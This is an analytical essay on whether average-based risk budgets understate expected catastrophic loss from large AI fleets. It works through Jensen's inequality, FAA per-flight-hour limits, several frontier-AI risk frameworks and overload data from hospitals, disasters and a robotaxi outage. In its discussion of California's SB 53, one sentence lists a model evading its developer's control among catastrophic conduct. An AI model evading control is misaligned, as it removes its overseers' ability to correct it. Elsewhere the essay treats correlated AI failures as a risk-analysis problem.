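# Do mean-based risk budgets understate expected catastrophic loss from many AI deployments?

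## Risk budgets, averages and Jensen's inequality

A risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on the harm, or the chance of harm, that an activity may cause. Often whoever sets the limit also divides it among the parts of the activity. According to ACT Wiki's *Risk budget*, corporate treasurers use the term both for the allocation of an organisation's total risk among its functions and for the risk the organisation plans to keep after taking every planned step to reduce it. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) apply the idea to AI. They define an AI system's risk as the expected size of the harm from its behaviour over a stated period. They set separate maxima for the risk from its datasets, its hardware and its models, and add the three to get the system's budget.

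Checking a risk budget means comparing its limit with a figure for the activity, usually some kind of average. In chemical engineering, AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines acceptable risk as the average rate of loss that people will tolerate from an activity. A mean-based budget is one that people check against an average. When many AI systems share one budget, "the average" can refer to several different numbers, and some of them can be well below the harm that the budget's owner should expect. The reason is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages and curves.

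A deployment is one AI system or agent in use at one place, and a fleet is all the deployments under one budget. Exposure is the quantity that determines the loss. Here it is S, the number of deployments that fail in a year. The loss function f gives the total harm for that number, so f(3) is the harm in a year with three failures.

### Expected value, variance and correlation

The expected value of an uncertain number is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. If a fleet is equally likely to have no failures in a year or 200, the expected number of failures S is E[S] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 200 = 100, although no year has 100. Durham University's *Expectation*, a chapter of course notes, interprets an expected value as either the average over a very long run of repetitions or the fair price of a bet that pays out S. For catastrophes, the betting interpretation is probably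 more natural, since nobody plans to live through many repetitions.

The same method gives the expected value of anything that depends on S. The expected harm, E[f(S)], is the sum of the harms in each possible year, each multiplied by that year's probability. Averaging the failures first and then calculating the harm gives f(E[S]), which is generally a different number.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. In the fleet with good and bad years, every outcome lies 100 failures away from the mean, so the variance is 100² = 10,000 and the standard deviation is 100. A fleet with exactly 100 failures every year has the same mean but zero variance, so you cannot tell the two fleets apart from the mean alone.

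Correlation, written as rho in later formulas, measures how far two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1. It is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. For two deployments, each year is scored as 1 if a deployment fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million, and the correlation is 0. If they fail only through a shared fault that takes down both, that chance is 1 in 10,000, and the correlation is 1. The expected number of failures per year is 2 in 10,000 in both cases.

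### Convex and concave losses

A loss function is convex if each further failure adds at least as much harm as the last, and concave if each adds no more than the last. A linear loss function, where every failure adds the same harm, is both. On a graph, a straight segment between any two points on a convex curve never falls below the curve, and one between two points on a concave curve never rises above it.

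The names go back to a lecture that J. L. W. V. Jensen gave to the Danish Mathematical Society in January 1905. Jensen (1905), in *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes*, defined a function as convex if, for any two inputs, the average of the two outputs is at least the output at the average input. One of the lecture's examples is xᵖ for positive x, which is convex when p is greater than 1 and concave when p is between 0 and 1. So harm that grows with the square of the number of failures is convex, and harm that grows with the square root is concave.

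### Jensen's inequality

For a convex loss function, expected loss is at least the loss at average exposure:

E[f(S)] ≥ f(E[S])

The inequality reverses for a concave function and becomes an equality for a linear one. Sam Savage, whose book renamed the inequality the "flaw of averages", writes in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (2026) that if a function is nonlinear and its inputs are uncertain, its average value is not its value at the average inputs. The two can still coincide by chance when a function bends both ways. Savage adds that most of the mathematicians and statisticians he asks have heard of the inequality but cannot tell him what it means.

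The fleet with 0 or 200 failures a year, each equally likely, averages 100 failures. If s failures cause a loss of f(s) = s²/100 units of harm, the loss at that average is 100²/100 = 100 units. But the actual loss each year is either 0 or 200²/100 = 400 units, so the expected loss is 200 units, twice the loss at the mean.

The good and bad years don't cancel out because the loss curve is steeper above the mean than below it. Compared with a year of 100 failures, losses are 100 units lower in the good year and 300 units higher in the bad year, so the average loss is higher even though the average number of failures is the same.

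A short argument shows that this happens with every convex function and every distribution, provided the averages exist. At the mean, draw a straight line that touches the curve and nowhere rises above it; a convex curve always has one. Averaging along a straight line gives the line's height at the mean, which is also the curve's height there. The curve is never below the line, so its average cannot be lower. With the quadratic loss one can write the whole thing out. For a year with d failures more than the mean of 100,

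f(100 + d) = 100 + 2d + d²/100

The first two terms are the straight line. The average of d is zero by definition, so the middle term averages to zero. The average of d² is the variance, so expected loss is 100 plus the variance divided by 100. Here that is 100 + 10,000/100 = 200, as before.

Jensen instead started from Cauchy's proof that the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean. Cauchy had proved this for two numbers, then four, then eight and so on. Jensen applied the same doubling to an arbitrary convex function, extended the result to any number of points, and then used a limiting argument to cover unequal weights. He thought nearly every known inequality between averages might be a special case of his result.

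### The size of the gap

We use two measures of the error below. The Jensen gap is the difference E[f(S)] − f(E[S]), in units of harm. The gap ratio is E[f(S)] / f(E[S]). In the example, the gap is 100 units and the ratio is 2.

Hu and Wang (2026) prove in *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle* that the gap is nonnegative for every distribution exactly when f is convex. So if a loss function bends the other way over some range, the loss at the mean exceeds the expected loss for some pattern of failures. They also show that, for a convex f, spreading the outcomes out without moving the mean never makes the gap smaller. When the loss is quadratic, halving the spread cuts the gap to a quarter of its size. If the fleet had 50 or 150 failures instead of 0 or 200, the possible losses would be 25 and 225, the expected loss 125 and the gap 25.

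Adding a linear term to the loss function doesn't change the gap between the expected loss and the loss at the mean, as Reid and Williamson (2009) also proved in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, but it does change their ratio. Suppose each failure adds one unit of harm to the quadratic part, so that f(s) = s + s²/100. In the example of a year with either 0 or 200 failures, the loss at the mean rises from 100 to 200 and the expected loss from 200 to 300. The gap stays at 100 units, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. A large ratio therefore requires the accelerating part of the harm to be large relative to the part that is proportional to the number of failures.

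With a concave loss, a budget based on average exposure overstates the expected loss and is too strict. Let f(s) = 10√s, which also gives 100 units at 100 failures. The loss is now about 141 units in the bad year and zero in the good year, so the expected loss is about 71. Biologists call this version the "fallacy of the average". *Performance in a variable world* describes an animal that spends half of each day at 21°C and half at 31°C. Its performance curve is concave over that range, so its average performance is lower than its performance at the average temperature of 26°C.

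### A fleet of one million

The calculations from here on use the same fleet of N = 1,000,000 deployments, each with a yearly chance p = 1/10,000 of failing, so the expected number of failures is Np = 100 a year. The loss function is the quadratic f(s) = s²/100, so the loss at the mean is 100 units. Such a fleet can have either 0 or 200 failures in a year. If a fault makes 200 randomly chosen deployments fail in half of all years, and none fail in the other half, each deployment still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year.

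A million deployments is not many by current standards. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models.

The quadratic is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. It is convenient because the gap between the expected loss and the loss at the mean depends only on the variance. Under it, the first failure of the year adds 0.01 units of harm, the hundredth adds 1.99 and the two-hundredth adds 3.99. Whether real harm from AI failures accelerates like this, or at all, is an empirical question. The formula is certainly not reliable over its whole range. If every deployment failed in one year, it would give a loss of 10 billion units, a hundred million times the loss at the mean.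 The failure probability is also an assumption.

### Three figures that people call the mean

Someone who says that a fleet is within budget "on average" may have any of these figures in mind:

- The expected total loss, E[f(S)]. This is the average of the harm that actually occurs, with every interaction between failures counted.
- The stand-alone sum. An assessor takes each deployment by itself, multiplies its chance of failing by the harm it would do if it were the only one to fail, and adds up the results. For the fleet this is N × p × f(1).
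- The loss at average exposure, f(E[S]), which is the harm in a year with exactly the average number of failures.

The expected total loss cannot understate expected loss, because they are the same quantity. An estimate of it may be wrong, but Jensen's inequality doesn't count against the figure itself. The expected total loss may still be a poor guide to the worst years, since an expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible (Srivastava, 2026, *R-BED*). The other two figures can be wrong even when every probability in them is correct. For the year of 0 or 200 failures, they are as follows under three loss functions that all give 100 units at 100 failures.

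| Loss function | Stand-alone sum | Loss at average exposure | Expected total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s (plain sum) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| s²/100 (convex) | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 10√s (concave) | 1,000 | 100 | 71 |

With the convex loss, the stand-alone sum is a much worse estimate of expected total loss than the loss at average exposure. The quadratic loss has two parts: each failure in a year adds 0.01 units, and each pair of failures in that year adds another 0.02. With 100 failures, the first part comes to 1 unit and the 4,950 pairs add 99. An assessor who looks at deployments one at a time counts only the first part, because the second arises only when at least two deployments fail. This omission of interactions is separate from the error described by Jensen's inequality, which concerns the loss at average exposure. For any convex loss that is zero when nothing fails, neither the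 stand-alone sum nor the loss at average exposure can exceed the expected total loss.

The first row of the table shows the case where a mean-based budget is safe. If total harm is a plain sum of the harms that the deployments do separately, all three figures agree, however strongly the failures depend on each other. This follows from linearity of expectation, which says that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. LibreTexts' *Linearity of Expectation* illustrates this with two dice, whose expected total is 7 even if someone controls them so that they act together, as long as each die by itself stays fair. Suppose the second die always copies the first. The expected total is still 7, but its variance doubles from about 5.8 to about 11.7. If the loss is the square of the total, its expected value is 49 plus the variance, so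 the dependence raises it from about 54.8 to about 60.7.

Srivastava applies linearity of expectation to AI losses, so the expected total loss equals the sum of the units' expected losses, even if the losses are not independent, provided the expectations are finite and no loss is counted twice. This is correct and consistent with the second row of the table, because the total depends on what one counts as a unit's loss. If each failed deployment is assigned its share of the harm that occurred, then in the bad year, when 200 failures do 400 units of harm, each share is 2 units. A deployment's expected share is 2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0002 units, and a million of these add up to 200, the expected total loss. The stand-alone assessor does the same calculation with 0.01 units per failure instead of 2.

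So dividing a budget among deployments is not a problem as long as the figure for each part includes the harm that arises only in combination with the others. Banerjee and Raju's three-part budget for a single system depends on the same condition. They describe the sum of their component risks as an approximation, acknowledge that interactions among the components may contribute to the risk of the whole, and rely on the rating and calibration procedure to include those interactions in the component figures. The sum is an expected total loss if the procedure succeeds, but the same formula gives a stand-alone sum if each component is rated in isolation.

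## How averages enter existing and proposed risk budgets

Airliners have had a risk budget based on an average since the 1960s. There are several proposals for AI, but developers mostly use other methods to decide what to release. All three figures that people call the mean appear in these budgets, sometimes two of them in the same document.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises makers of large airliners to keep the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition at or below about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure condition is an effect of one or more failures on the aircraft or its occupants, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, which usually means losing the aircraft.

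The number comes from Concorde. According to the history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours. Proving that meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which turned out to be too laborious. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

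(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The FAA took over the approach in 1982 and still uses the same figure.

Engineers can check these shares one at a time. The shares add up to the intended total even if the conditions depend on each other, because expected values always add. The sum can exceed that total if an aircraft has more than 100 catastrophic conditions. For example, 300 conditions at the limit would give 3 in 10 million. The FAA also accepts a calculated value of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, so even 100 conditions could reach 3 in 10 million.

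Individual shares of a risk budget can look negligible even when their total is not. Suppose all aircraft of one type fly a combined 100 million hours before the last one retires. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have an expected count of 0.1 over those hours, which roughly fits the FAA's description of such conditions as ones that nobody anticipates in the whole life of a type. A hundred such conditions would have a combined expected count of 10. However, the FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals.

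The mean in this budget is the expected number of catastrophes, so a crash that kills two people counts as much as one that kills 400, and a second crash in the same month adds as much as the first. The budget defines loss as linear in the number of crashes, so Jensen's inequality produces no gap when the crashes are added up. If the harm to the public grows faster than the number of crashes, the budget omits the additional harm.

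The inequality does matter one step earlier, when engineers calculate each probability. The FAA defines the average probability per flight-hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. But engineers normally calculate the probability for a single flight of average length and divide it by that length. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) already based its limits on a flight of mean duration. This shortcut gives the loss at average exposure, where exposure is flight time.

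It goes wrong when the probability rises faster than flight time. Say a catastrophe requires two components to fail on the same flight. Both work at take-off, and each fails independently at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. On a flight of t hours, the probability that both fail is about t² in 10 billion. If half of all flights last one hour and half last nine, the average flight lasts five, and the two methods give:

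- Flight of average length: 5² ÷ 5 = 5 in 10 billion per hour.
- Whole fleet: ½ × (1² + 9²) ÷ 5 = 8.2 in 10 billion per hour.

The gap ratio is 1.64. The FAA's long-established mean-based budget already has a correction for this error. If the two methods are likely to differ significantly, manufacturers must use a better model. The FAA's example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the limit must hold for that phase and can't be averaged over the whole flight.

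It also has a requirement that involves no averaging. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and any set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Independence matters because the very small probabilities are usually calculated by multiplying larger ones. Two components that each fail on 1 flight in 30,000 will both fail on about 1 flight in a billion if they are independent, but on 1 in 30,000 if a single cause disables both.

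### Average risk and the risk of a particular flight

An average risk per flight can be correct even when most of the risk falls on a few flights. A latent failure, such as a dead backup pump, is one that nobody detects when it happens. The aircraft may then fly for weeks in a state where one more failure would cause a catastrophe. Engineers call the risk under such a known condition "specific risk".

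Regulators took a long time to agree on how to limit the risk from latent (hidden) failures in aircraft. The FAA (2006) noted that earlier working groups had made varying recommendations on the safety of critical systems. A new group reported in 2010, European regulators adopted its recommendations in 2020, and the United States followed with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA said it made the change because weak standards for latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Its old rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe.

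The new rule keeps the one-in-a-billion limit. It adds two more limits for catastrophes that require only two failures, if either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour.

The FAA gives an example of two failures that together meet the average limit but not the new one. The first is hidden and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The second is active and occurs at a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours. On a 2.5-hour flight, the probability of both is 5 in 10 billion, or 2 in 10 billion per hour, which is well within the average limit. But if the hidden failure is already present when the flight starts, the probability of catastrophe is 2 in 100,000 per hour, which is twice the new limit and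 100,000 times the average calculated above.

Part of the dispute over the rule was about which failure probabilities to add together. Boeing suggested applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to "the latent failure". The FAA chose wording closer to the European rule so that manufacturers would count the combined probability of all the latent failures. It applies the same principle to active failures. In the worked example, another active failure occurs at 1 per 100,000 hours and would just meet the limit by itself. It does not comply because it can follow the same latent failure as the first one, and their combined rate exceeds the limit. Garmin objected to a draft that applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure, including those that cause harm only in combination with several others. The FAA agreed and made the limit binding only for the two-failure combinations.

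Limits on specific risk cap how dangerous any one flight may be. They don't correct an average that is too low, since the expected number of catastrophes is the same whether the danger is spread evenly over all flights or concentrated on a few. For the AI fleet with 0 or 200 failures a year, the nearest equivalent would be a cap on the 400-unit loss in a year when the shared fault is present, alongside the budget for the expected loss of 200 units.

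### Proposals for AI

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers commit to a risk tolerance, a level of risk they will not exceed. They prefer to express it as "probability times severity per unit of time", but their example is a different kind of rule, a limit of X% on the yearly chance of $Y million in economic damage. A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% yearly chance of losing $50 billion have the same product, $5 million a year, so a budget for the product treats them alike. A 1% limit on the yearly chance of losing $500 million or more would also allow a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, even though that product is $500 million a year.

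A developer can calculate the expected total loss by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its loss and adding up the products. A rule that only limits the chance of exceeding some level of damage doesn't use a mean. For harms that are hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues accept a probability limit on a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

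They define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and think regulators should set it. Until regulators do, each developer would set its own, so the aggregate risk would depend on the number of developers. If ten developers each allow a 10% yearly chance of the infrastructure scenario, and the chances are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in a year is about 65%. Keeping the total to 10% would limit each developer to about 1%.

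Campos and colleagues also cite aviation as a model, and they say the FAA accepts one catastrophic accident per billion flight-hours, equivalent to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. But that figure is the allowance for only one failure condition. The British total for all of an aircraft's systems was 100 times higher, or about one in 1,142 years, and the regulators started from a severe-accident rate of one in 114 years. Anyone who applies the one-in-a-billion figure to AI needs to decide first whether it covers one way of failing, one system or the whole industry.

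For daily use, Campos and colleagues would turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for what a model can do and one for how well its safeguards work. Experts would help connect these thresholds to harm. For instance, they might estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Multiplying that increase for one group by the number of groups and the damage from one attack gives a stand-alone sum, which is too low if simultaneous attacks do more damage than the same attacks spread out over time.

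*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for each category. It mentions risk budgets only briefly, as something managers could create to balance safety and cost once they have quantified likelihood and severity. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm from a system might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

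The mean here is the expected harm of one system, so whether it includes interactions depends on what counts as a system. If a system is a model together with everyone who uses it, the mean can include the extra harm when many copies fail at once. Adding the means of several such systems still gives a stand-alone sum, which leaves out interactions between them. Five systems that each have a 1% chance of serious harm have the same expected number of serious harms as the one unacceptable system with a 5% chance. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all companies collectively, and that it is difficult to work out the overall level of risk or how different systems might interact to cause unforeseen harm.

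In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of a limit on how far a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Because this limit applies to each system separately, several systems could each stay within it and together raise the likelihood by much more. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

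Banerjee and Raju's budget is the most literal use of a mean among these proposals, because it limits expected loss itself. Each of its three components has to stay within its own maximum, so safe hardware can't make up for a risky dataset. Banerjee and Raju also want the component risks to stay within their limits over a chosen period with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. These limits still apply to expected losses, not to the losses that actually occur. For example, a system with a steady 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss of 10 million units has an expected loss of 1,000 units a year. It would comply with a budget of 1,000 every year with certainty, even in a year when the loss occurred.

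The mean in their budget is the expected total loss for only one monitored system. They list interactions among several AI systems as a source of risk that users could add as a component. If an operator leaves that component out and rates each of a million deployments by its own behaviour, the million budgets add up to the stand-alone sum, which for the example fleet is 1 unit instead of 200.

Srivastava further breaks down expected loss per request or transaction into the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the controls and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. Interactions between failures can enter only through average severity. An evaluator who measures severity by making one agent fail in a test environment would miss these interactions and get the stand-alone sum.

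Srivastava's framework requires a stressed loss as well as an expected loss. The stressed loss is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, and nobody has to assign that scenario a probability. The scenario has to cover the failure of a shared component, correlated exposures and concentration. There must be at least one scenario for each high-consequence harm on record and for any system with authority to act at scale. Without one, the claim that the organisation can withstand such an event counts as unresolved, however low the expected loss is. For the example fleet, the record would show an expected loss of 200 units and a stressed loss of 400. Srivastava says that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically. The framework also assesses one configured system at a time, so a fault shared with other organisations' systems appears only if the assessor includes it in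 the scenario.

### Capability thresholds and single incidents

AI developers have mostly not used these budgets. Caputo and colleagues found in 2025 that most risk management relied on capability evaluations, in which a developer tests what a model can do and tightens safeguards once it passes some level. These tests are fairly simple to run and don't require uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. But they can miss dangers when a model's abilities are uneven, and they give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

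Campos and colleagues reported the same year that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they propose. Developers set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a form that most outsiders can't interpret. Stelling and colleagues (2025) later scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

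So the criticism that mean-based budgets understate expected loss applies mainly to proposed budgets. A capability threshold can't understate expected loss, because it contains no estimate of it. The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of deployments, so a model just below it passes whether a company runs one copy or a million.

Lawmakers have so far defined catastrophe by the size of an event. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve conduct listed in the law, such as a model helping to create mass-casualty weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human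 oversight, or evading its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability.

The definition therefore counts only harm from a single incident. A thousand separate incidents that each destroy $10 million of property add up to $10 billion, but none of them reaches the threshold. The definition also leaves out any extra harm that arises because many smaller incidents fall in the same year, for example because they overwhelm the people who respond to them. It is less clear how the definition treats failures with a shared cause. Suppose a faulty update makes 200 deployments fail, with $6 million of damage at each. The total of $1.2 billion is above the threshold if the failures count as one incident, but each failure is far below it if they count separately.

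### The case for averages

People keep proposing averages despite these problems in large part because averages can be added across systems. The Concorde regulators couldn't realistically analyse every hazard jointly, and adding up the risks allowed separate teams to work on separate systems. A limit on the worst 1% of years can't be divided in this way, because the worst years of the parts need not be the worst years of the whole.

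Averages also put different risks on one scale, whereas capability thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks have no common unit. Caputo and colleagues argue that estimates of expected harm would show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe, and would help people compare developers and eventually weigh risks against benefits.

An average is also comparatively easy to audit. Srivastava calculates that 2,995 independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, about 30,000 trials are needed to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate in the example fleet. An auditor could collect 30,000 deployment-years from a small part of a fleet of a million, but measuring how often deployments fail together takes many years of data on the whole fleet.

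But the audit works only if the trials are independent. The fleet with 0 or 200 failures has no failures in half of all years. An auditor who saw such a year and treated it as a million independent trials would conclude that the yearly chance of failure is below 3 in a million, when it is 100 in a million. Even the stand-alone sum would then be too low, before anyone had chosen a loss function.

Aviation's safety record is probably the best practical argument for a mean-based budget. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. It credits that result to the numbers together with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, and says that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The record therefore supports an average combined with a ban on catastrophic single failures, but it is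 little evidence of how well an average would work by itself.

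## When harm grows faster than the number of failures, and when it grows slower

A budget based on average exposure is too low only if harm accelerates as failures accumulate, at least over part of the range a fleet might experience. The quadratic loss function assumes that it does. Real harm could accelerate because the people who deal with failures run out of capacity, because failing agents make other agents fail, or because people lose the ability to catch mistakes. It could also level off, for instance when later failures hit things that earlier ones already destroyed. Most of the measurements come from hospitals and natural disasters, so for AI they are only analogies.

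### Overloaded responders

Suppose a fleet's operator has enough staff to deal with 150 failures a year. A failure does 1 unit of harm if someone deals with it and 3 units if nobody does, so a year with 100 failures causes 100 units of harm. If 0 and 200 failures are equally likely, the year with 200 causes 150 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 300 units, so the expected loss is 150 and the gap ratio is 1.5. If 50 and 150 failures are equally likely, the expected loss is 100, because the staff can deal with every failure in either case. Overload creates a gap only if the number of failures in a year could exceed what the staff can handle.

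The best measurements of this effect come from hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals* (Kadri, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. It calculates a monthly surge index for each hospital, which is the severity-weighted COVID-19 caseload relative to the number of beds before the pandemic. It then ranks the hospital-months by this index and compares the odds that a patient died or was discharged to hospice, adjusting for the patients' own risks.

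| Rank of the hospital-month on the surge index | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Below the 50th percentile | 1 (reference) |
| 50th to 75th | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 |

An estimated 5,868 deaths, or 23% of the total, were potentially attributable to strain on hospitals (95% confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171).

An odds ratio of 2 doesn't quite double the risk. If 15% of patients die in a quiet month, the odds of death are 15 to 85. Doubling them gives 30 to 85, or a 26% risk. Suppose a hospital went from 100 patients at the lower risk to 200 at the higher one. Deaths would rise from 15 to 52, while a proportional increase would give 30. These patient numbers are invented. The percentiles rank the months but don't measure how much busier one was than another, so the table can't be turned directly into a loss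 function.

According to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*, 19% of the patients were in hospitals in the top percentile of the surge index, but an average over hospital-months gives these busiest months about 1% of the weight.

Kadri and colleagues acknowledge that patients in overwhelmed hospitals may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. But the association held on ordinary wards, in intensive care and among intubated patients. It was also stronger from June to August than in the spring, even though doctors had better treatments by then. CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths* reports that a follow-up at 620 hospitals in the second half of 2021 found that high caseloads reduced survival in all four types of hospital examined.

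Other hospital data look more linear. In *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, which covers hospitals in Ontario and Alberta, COVID-19 patients also died more often during surges (odds ratio 1.80), but death rates for five other conditions did not change significantly. Hospitals may have protected those patients by cutting back other care.

*Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* covers 415,584 admissions to 144 Austrian intensive care units between 2013 and 2022. Over the decade, the risk of death in units above 100% of capacity was not significantly higher than in units that were 76% to 100% full, but from 2020 to 2022 it was 18% higher. The risk was also 9% higher in units that were at most half full than in the 76%-to-100% group, possibly because the staff had less practice. If low occupancy causes that higher risk,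 deaths at first grow more slowly than the number of patients, and faster only under extreme load.

Total economic losses from disasters also seem to grow faster than direct losses. *An adaptive regional input-output model* (Hallegatte, 2008) simulates Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina. The model tracks how lost production in one sector affects its suppliers and customers, and how a shortage of construction capacity delays rebuilding. Direct losses of $107 billion led to total losses of $149 billion. In simulations of other disasters, total losses rose nonlinearly once direct losses exceeded $50 billion, and were twice the direct losses when those exceeded $200 billion.

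If a region is equally likely to have direct losses of zero or $214 billion, its average direct loss is $107 billion. Hallegatte's figures put total losses at about $428 billion in the bad case, so the expected total loss is $214 billion. The total loss at the average direct loss is only $149 billion, which gives a gap ratio of about 1.4. Hallegatte (2007) reported that modelled total losses rise "like the square of direct losses", as in the quadratic loss function used here. The 2008 figures imply slower growth, with an exponent of about 1.6 between the Katrina figure and $200 billion.

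Only the Katrina simulation could be compared with what happened, so the doubling at $200 billion is an extrapolation. Hallegatte (2012) found in *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories* that a revised model was extremely sensitive to several uncertain parameters. Hallegatte also notes in *The Indirect Cost of Natural Disasters* that the wider economy reduces the immediate loss if it has enough idle resources, and enlarges it if supply problems stop undamaged businesses from producing.

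At least one AI fleet has clearly been overloaded. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

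Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, also pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could mean freeing particular cars first. Ten stalled cars in one street can therefore do more harm than ten in different parts of the city. This supports the idea that harm can grow faster than the number of failures. But the harm was mainly delay, and we can't estimate how fast it grew because Waymo published no figures on how delays increased with the number of requests.

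Overload depends on responders' capacity staying fixed while failures increase. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, makes this easy to see in a model of one firm's cyber risk. The firm deploys AI over a scope a and spends d on security. Its chance of a breach is a/(a + d), and the damage from a breach is proportional to a. Expected loss is therefore proportional to

a²/(a + d)

With d fixed at 1, expected loss is convex in the scope, a. If the scope is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the expected loss is 0.67, compared with 0.5 at the average scope of 1. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the expected loss is 1.38, compared with 1.33 at the average scope of 2. The gap shrinks because the curve becomes almost straight once a breach is nearly certain. If security spending grows in proportion to scope, the chance of a breach stays constant and expected loss is linear at every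 scope. Choi assumes these relationships and doesn't estimate them from data.

### Spread between agents

Failures can also cause further failures. Let b, the branching ratio, be the average number of other agents that each failing agent directly causes to fail. One initial failure leads on average to b more, those lead to b² more, and so on. If b is below 1, the total including the first is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

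The formula gives 2 failures when b is 0.5 and 10 when b is 0.9. If an operator thinks the two values of b are equally likely, the expected number of failures is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Putting the average b of 0.7 into the formula gives 3.3, so the gap ratio is 1.8.

The error in the example comes from uncertainty about b, because total failures are convex in b. If b is known and constant, doubling the initial failures doubles the total, so the average number of initial failures is enough to estimate the expected total.

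Spread matters in a second way if the loss function is convex, because it bunches failures together. Take a fleet that averages 100 failures a year in total, including the ones that spread. Assume that initial failures are independent, and that each failure causes a random number of others that follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of rare, independent events). The expected number of initial failures is 100(1 − b), and the average squared size of the resulting cascades is 1/(1 − b)³. Multiplying these gives the variance of the yearly total:

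100/(1 − b)²

With no spread, the variance is 100 and the expected loss under the quadratic function is 101 units. With b = 0.5, the expected loss is 104. With b = 0.9, the variance reaches 10,000 and the expected loss 200, the same as for the fleet with either 0 or 200 failures. When the average already includes the failures caused by spread, moderate spread barely raises the expected loss here, but spread close to the threshold of 1 can nearly double it.

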